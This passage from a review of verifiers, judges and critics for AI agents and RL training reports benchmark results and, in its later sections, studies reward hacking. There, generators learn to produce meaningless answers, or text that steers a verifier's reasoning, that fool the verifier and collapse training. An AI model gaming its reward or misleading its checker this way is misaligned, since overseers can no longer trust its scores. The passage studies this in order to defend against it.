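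The gain of 15.9 points over random choice applies to the 148 mixed tasks and amounts to about 24 more tasks solved, or just under 5 points on the full benchmark. Four of the eight attempts came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four from Claude Opus 4.5. When the critic chose among one agent's four attempts, the gain was only 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus. The larger gain may come partly from having more attempts to choose from and partly from recognising the stronger agent's work.

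OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* also describes accepting the first attempt that scores above a threshold. This took 1.35 attempts on average and beat random choice by 17.7 points on the mixed tasks. But the benchmark-trained critic gained 12.9 points by the same rule, even though its best-of-eight choices were worse than random, so the 17.7-point gain is weak evidence that a critic can identify good attempts.

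Wang, Chen and colleagues also used the critic to select training data for a 30-billion-parameter coding agent. The agent solved 46.6% of SWE-bench Verified before this training and 47.8% after it. Training on segments whose code had actually survived raised the figure to 50.4%, so selecting data by real outcomes worked better than selecting it by the critic's predictions.

### Judges that can inspect the result

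The OpenHands critic reads only the record of the agent's work and, unlike the judges in *VeriCUA*, can't inspect the result. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much direct inspection helps a judge. They used 516 recorded attempts at 155 tasks involving web research, files and databases, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, they replayed the agent's actions so that the judge could examine the resulting files, database or screen.

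| Judge | F1, reading the record only | F1, able to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1 | not tested |

Each judge gained about 13 points with no change to the model, so the gain comes from access to tools and the environment. The gain varied widely by task, with GPT-5 mini gaining 31 points on slide presentations and less than 2 on databases. More reasoning did not substitute for this access, since GPT-5 mini did worse at its highest reasoning setting than at the middle one. Allowing more rounds of inspection helped.

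These judges are still unreliable. A judge that accepted every attempt would have an F1 of 66.7 if half the attempts succeeded, and most of the judges that only read the record scored below that. Shi and colleagues' conclusion that judges with tools beat the best ones without holds only for DeepSeek-V3.2, since GPT-5 mini with tools scored below Gemini 3 Pro without tools.

A judge can also look in the wrong place or misread what it finds. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) therefore use one model to gather evidence and a separate check to compare each claim with its source. In their example, an agent replied only that it had updated a spending report. The report listed $1,147 in Amazon purchases, but the account data the agent had retrieved showed $1,832.48. On 2,586 requirements that people had judged, this verifier reached an F1 of 0.96 for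 spotting unmet ones. The best earlier verifier reached 0.92 at a higher cost, and one that saw only the agent's reply reached 0.65. All three ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a far larger model than the students in this report.

Inspecting evidence outside the answer matters less when the answer already contains everything needed to judge it. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found uneven gains from agent judges on tests where the judge picks the preferred answer.

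### Advising an agent while it works

Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, trained small critics to guide a coding agent while it works, because a verifier that only checks finished attempts can't correct one that is going wrong. The agent stays unchanged. Every 5 or 10 steps, the critic reads the task, the agent's work so far and its own earlier advice. It checks for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a failed step, and adds a sentence or two of guidance to the agent's context. The critic is not allowed to write commands or code.

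The teacher, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote critiques advising two agents on 500 training tasks. These tasks differed from the test tasks but came from the same software projects. Gandhi and colleagues dropped critiques in the wrong format and kept the rest, whether or not the advice was good. They then fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on the critiques they kept.

The students learned to identify errors better than they learned to give advice. In a sample of 132 critiques, another model judged 67% of the teacher's guidance to be both correct and specific, compared with 29% of a student's. Most of the student's other guidance was broadly right but vague, and 18% of all its guidance was wrong. The team also trained the smaller student with a round of direct preference optimization. The student wrote ten critiques at each point, and Opus picked the best and worst as a training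 pair.

The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks that each agent solved. The 4-billion-parameter critic had both stages of training, while the 8-billion-parameter critic had only fine-tuning.

| Agent | No critic | Untrained 4B critic | Trained 4B critic | Trained 8B critic | Opus as critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8 | 10.2 | 14.4 | 13.8 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0 | 20.2 | 26.2 | 25.2 | 38.2 |
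| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.8 | 13.0 | – |
| GLM-4.7-Flash (30B) | 21.6 | 29.8 | 35.8 | 37.6 | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4 | 16.8 | 34.8 | 31.4 | – |
| o3-mini | 19.0 | 20.4 | 28.2 | 29.4 | – |

The better of the two trained critics added between 5.6 and 16.0 points. According to a blog post by Vaughan (2026) with the same main title as the paper, the paper's June 2026 version reported smaller gains of 3.8 to 5.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter critic. In the current version, that critic added 5.0 and 5.2 points for the two Qwen agents and 10 to 16 points for the others.

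Some of the improvement may come from reminding agents to finish. The critic is instructed to recommend submitting the work once an agent has used 100 of its 150 steps. Agents without a critic got no such reminder, and GLM-4.7-Flash submitted a patch in only 36% of its runs. It did so in 70% with an untrained critic and in 83% with the 8-billion-parameter student. A fixed message at step 100 might have produced part of this gain with almost no extra computation.

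The results for GPT-OSS-120B are better evidence that the training helps, because this model already submitted a patch 95% of the time. An untrained critic lowered its success rate, while a trained critic of the same size raised it by 14.4 points. Untrained critics tended to give the same advice regardless of what had happened. Of the 354 errors that an untrained 8-billion-parameter critic reported, 330 were about insufficient checking, and the critic usually advised running a test. In one case with a trained critic, an agent's editing command kept inserting extra copies of a method into a file. The critic pointed out the repetition and told the agent to edit the file another way, and ten steps later the agent submitted a correct patch.

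A critic's advice can also make tasks cheaper to run. Qwen3-Next-80B cost about 8 cents per task without a critic and 3 cents with the 8-billion-parameter critic, because it needed fewer steps. With Opus as its critic, it cost 17 cents. These figures exclude the cost of training the critic.

Opus did even better when it was free to suggest code, raising Qwen3-32B to 40.6%. But in 23 of the 50 tasks that Gandhi and colleagues examined, the agent copied more than 30% of its patch from the critic, so Opus was partly solving the problem itself. Students trained on detailed critiques did worse than those trained on general guidance by 1.2 and 0.6 points, or six and three tasks out of 500. Differences this small barely support the advice in the paper's title.

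All six agents were weak, solving at most 22% of the tasks without the critic. A stronger agent makes fewer obvious mistakes, so an 8-billion-parameter critic may find little to correct. The gains also shrank to 2 points for each Qwen agent on 300 problems in programming languages absent from the critic's training.

### Using a verifier as the reward

During training, the generator changes in response to the verifier's mistakes. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tracked this in *From Accuracy to Robustness* while training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with known answers. A program compared each of the model's answers with the known one, and a small verifier rechecked those the program rejected, since many were right but written differently.

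One verifier was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Huang and colleagues used rejection sampling to fine-tune a second copy to verify answers. On a fixed set of answers, the fine-tuned copy recognised 62% of the right answers, up from 49% before fine-tuning, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were right. During reinforcement learning, the researchers regularly compared each verifier's rewards with GPT-4o's judgements, which closely matched human judgements.

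| Source of the reward | Generator's average score at its best | Did the reward stay close to GPT-4o's judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Program only | 55.0 | Yes |
| Program and untrained verifier | 57.3 | Yes |
| Program and fine-tuned verifier | 55.6 | Until about iteration 450 |

The more accurate verifier worked less well as a reward. After about 450 iterations, the rewards it gave rose sharply while GPT-4o's fell, because the generator had learned to write meaningless answers that the verifier accepted, and training then collapsed. The table doesn't show this collapse because it reports each run's best point.

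Researchers call this *reward hacking*. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a less extreme form when it trained generators to meet lists of requirements for medical answers. It compared a weak verifier, GPT-4o mini, with a stronger one, and used a panel of leading models to recheck their verdicts. Early in training, the panel rejected about 39% of the requirements that the weak verifier had newly begun to accept as met, and by the end it rejected about 64%. The generator's true score peaked at step 200 with the weak verifier but was still improving at the end of training with the strong one.

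*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests judges that, unlike these verifiers, were distilled. Their teacher was a "gold-standard" judge, which later scored the generators trained with the student judges. According to Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, generators exploited the students that gave verdicts without reasoning, whatever their size. Students that had also learned the teacher's reasoning trained generators that scored well with the teacher, but did so by finding answers that fooled it too. Copying the teacher more faithfully seems to have passed on its weaknesses, and the training would have looked successful in a test that relied on the teacher.

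Small verifiers can still provide useful rewards for training. Gupta and Joshi report that a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, used only when a program rejected an answer, improved the generator by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower. Another verifier was far more accurate than the program it replaced but improved the generator by only 0.8 points.

### Why accuracy on ordinary answers isn't enough

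Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of right answers that it rejects. A right answer then earns an average reward of $1 - \rho^-$ and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$, so the advantage of being right is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

If the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, $J$ is the difference between these rates, 0.7. Random mistakes reduce $J$, but training still favours right answers as long as $J$ is positive. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the generator's final accuracy fell only from 75.9% to 72.0%.

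The calculation treats all wrong answers alike, so it fails when the verifier always accepts one kind. Suppose ordinary attempts at some hard problems earn a reward 40% of the time, and a certain kind of meaningless answer always earns one. At first, only one answer in 1,000 is of this kind, so it hardly affects the verifier's measured accuracy. If each round of training makes answers more common in proportion to their reward, the odds of a meaningless answer grow by a factor of 1/0.4 = 2.5 per round. After eight rounds, about 60% of the answers are meaningless, assuming that ordinary attempts have not improved. The verifier still gets the same score on the original answers, but they are no longer representative of what the generator writes.

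The example also suggests that a weakness does little harm unless the generator at least occasionally produces the bad answer and that answer earns more than an ordinary attempt. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled test in which an error that the generator could reliably trigger cut its accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. The generator did not exploit a similar error that worked only half the time. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that hacking increases when the same mistake works on many problems. Because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, rewarding the trick on one makes it more likely on the others. This effect disappeared when the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the model.

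Written critiques may give the generator more to exploit. Huang and colleagues found that text in an answer could steer a verifier's reasoning before it reached a verdict. Fine-tuning made their own verifier easier to mislead, raising the success rate of one type of misleading text from 22% to 35%. They then trained a generator with a 3-billion-parameter verifier that gives only a verdict, and the verifier's rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's throughout training. The two verifiers also differed in size and training data, so the lack of a critique may not fully explain the result. In *ScalePRM*'s experiments, by contrast, the student that wrote reasons provided the better reward.

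### Retraining on the failures

Training a verifier to reject answers that have fooled it can remove known weaknesses but leave others. Gupta and Joshi describe a test in which researchers searched for text that misled a judge, then fine-tuned the judge on what they found. Over ten training runs, the average number of false acceptances fell from 655 to 42. Retraining also prevented all eight of the collapses that had occurred with the original judges across two datasets. But a fresh search found new text that the retrained judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time. A longer or more capable training run might expose these remaining weaknesses.

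*Cooper* (2025) keeps updating the verifier while the generator trains, so the verifier learns from the generator's current answers. This reduced reward hacking, but the method needs problems where a program can identify right answers. A narrower fix was enough in *Gaia2* (2026), a test for agents, where an agent exploited the verifier during training until the developers added one more check.

In the controlled tests that Gupta and Joshi describe, using a trusted verifier at every tenth step only slowed the damage from milder errors. Preventing a collapse required using it at every second step, and even then the generator kept producing the bad answers.

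*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, recommends scoring a trained system twice, once with the verifier used in training and once with a panel not used in training. A system that has only learned to satisfy its own verifier should fail the second test. This works only if the panel's weaknesses differ from those of the training verifier, and the gold-standard judge and its student models shared weaknesses.
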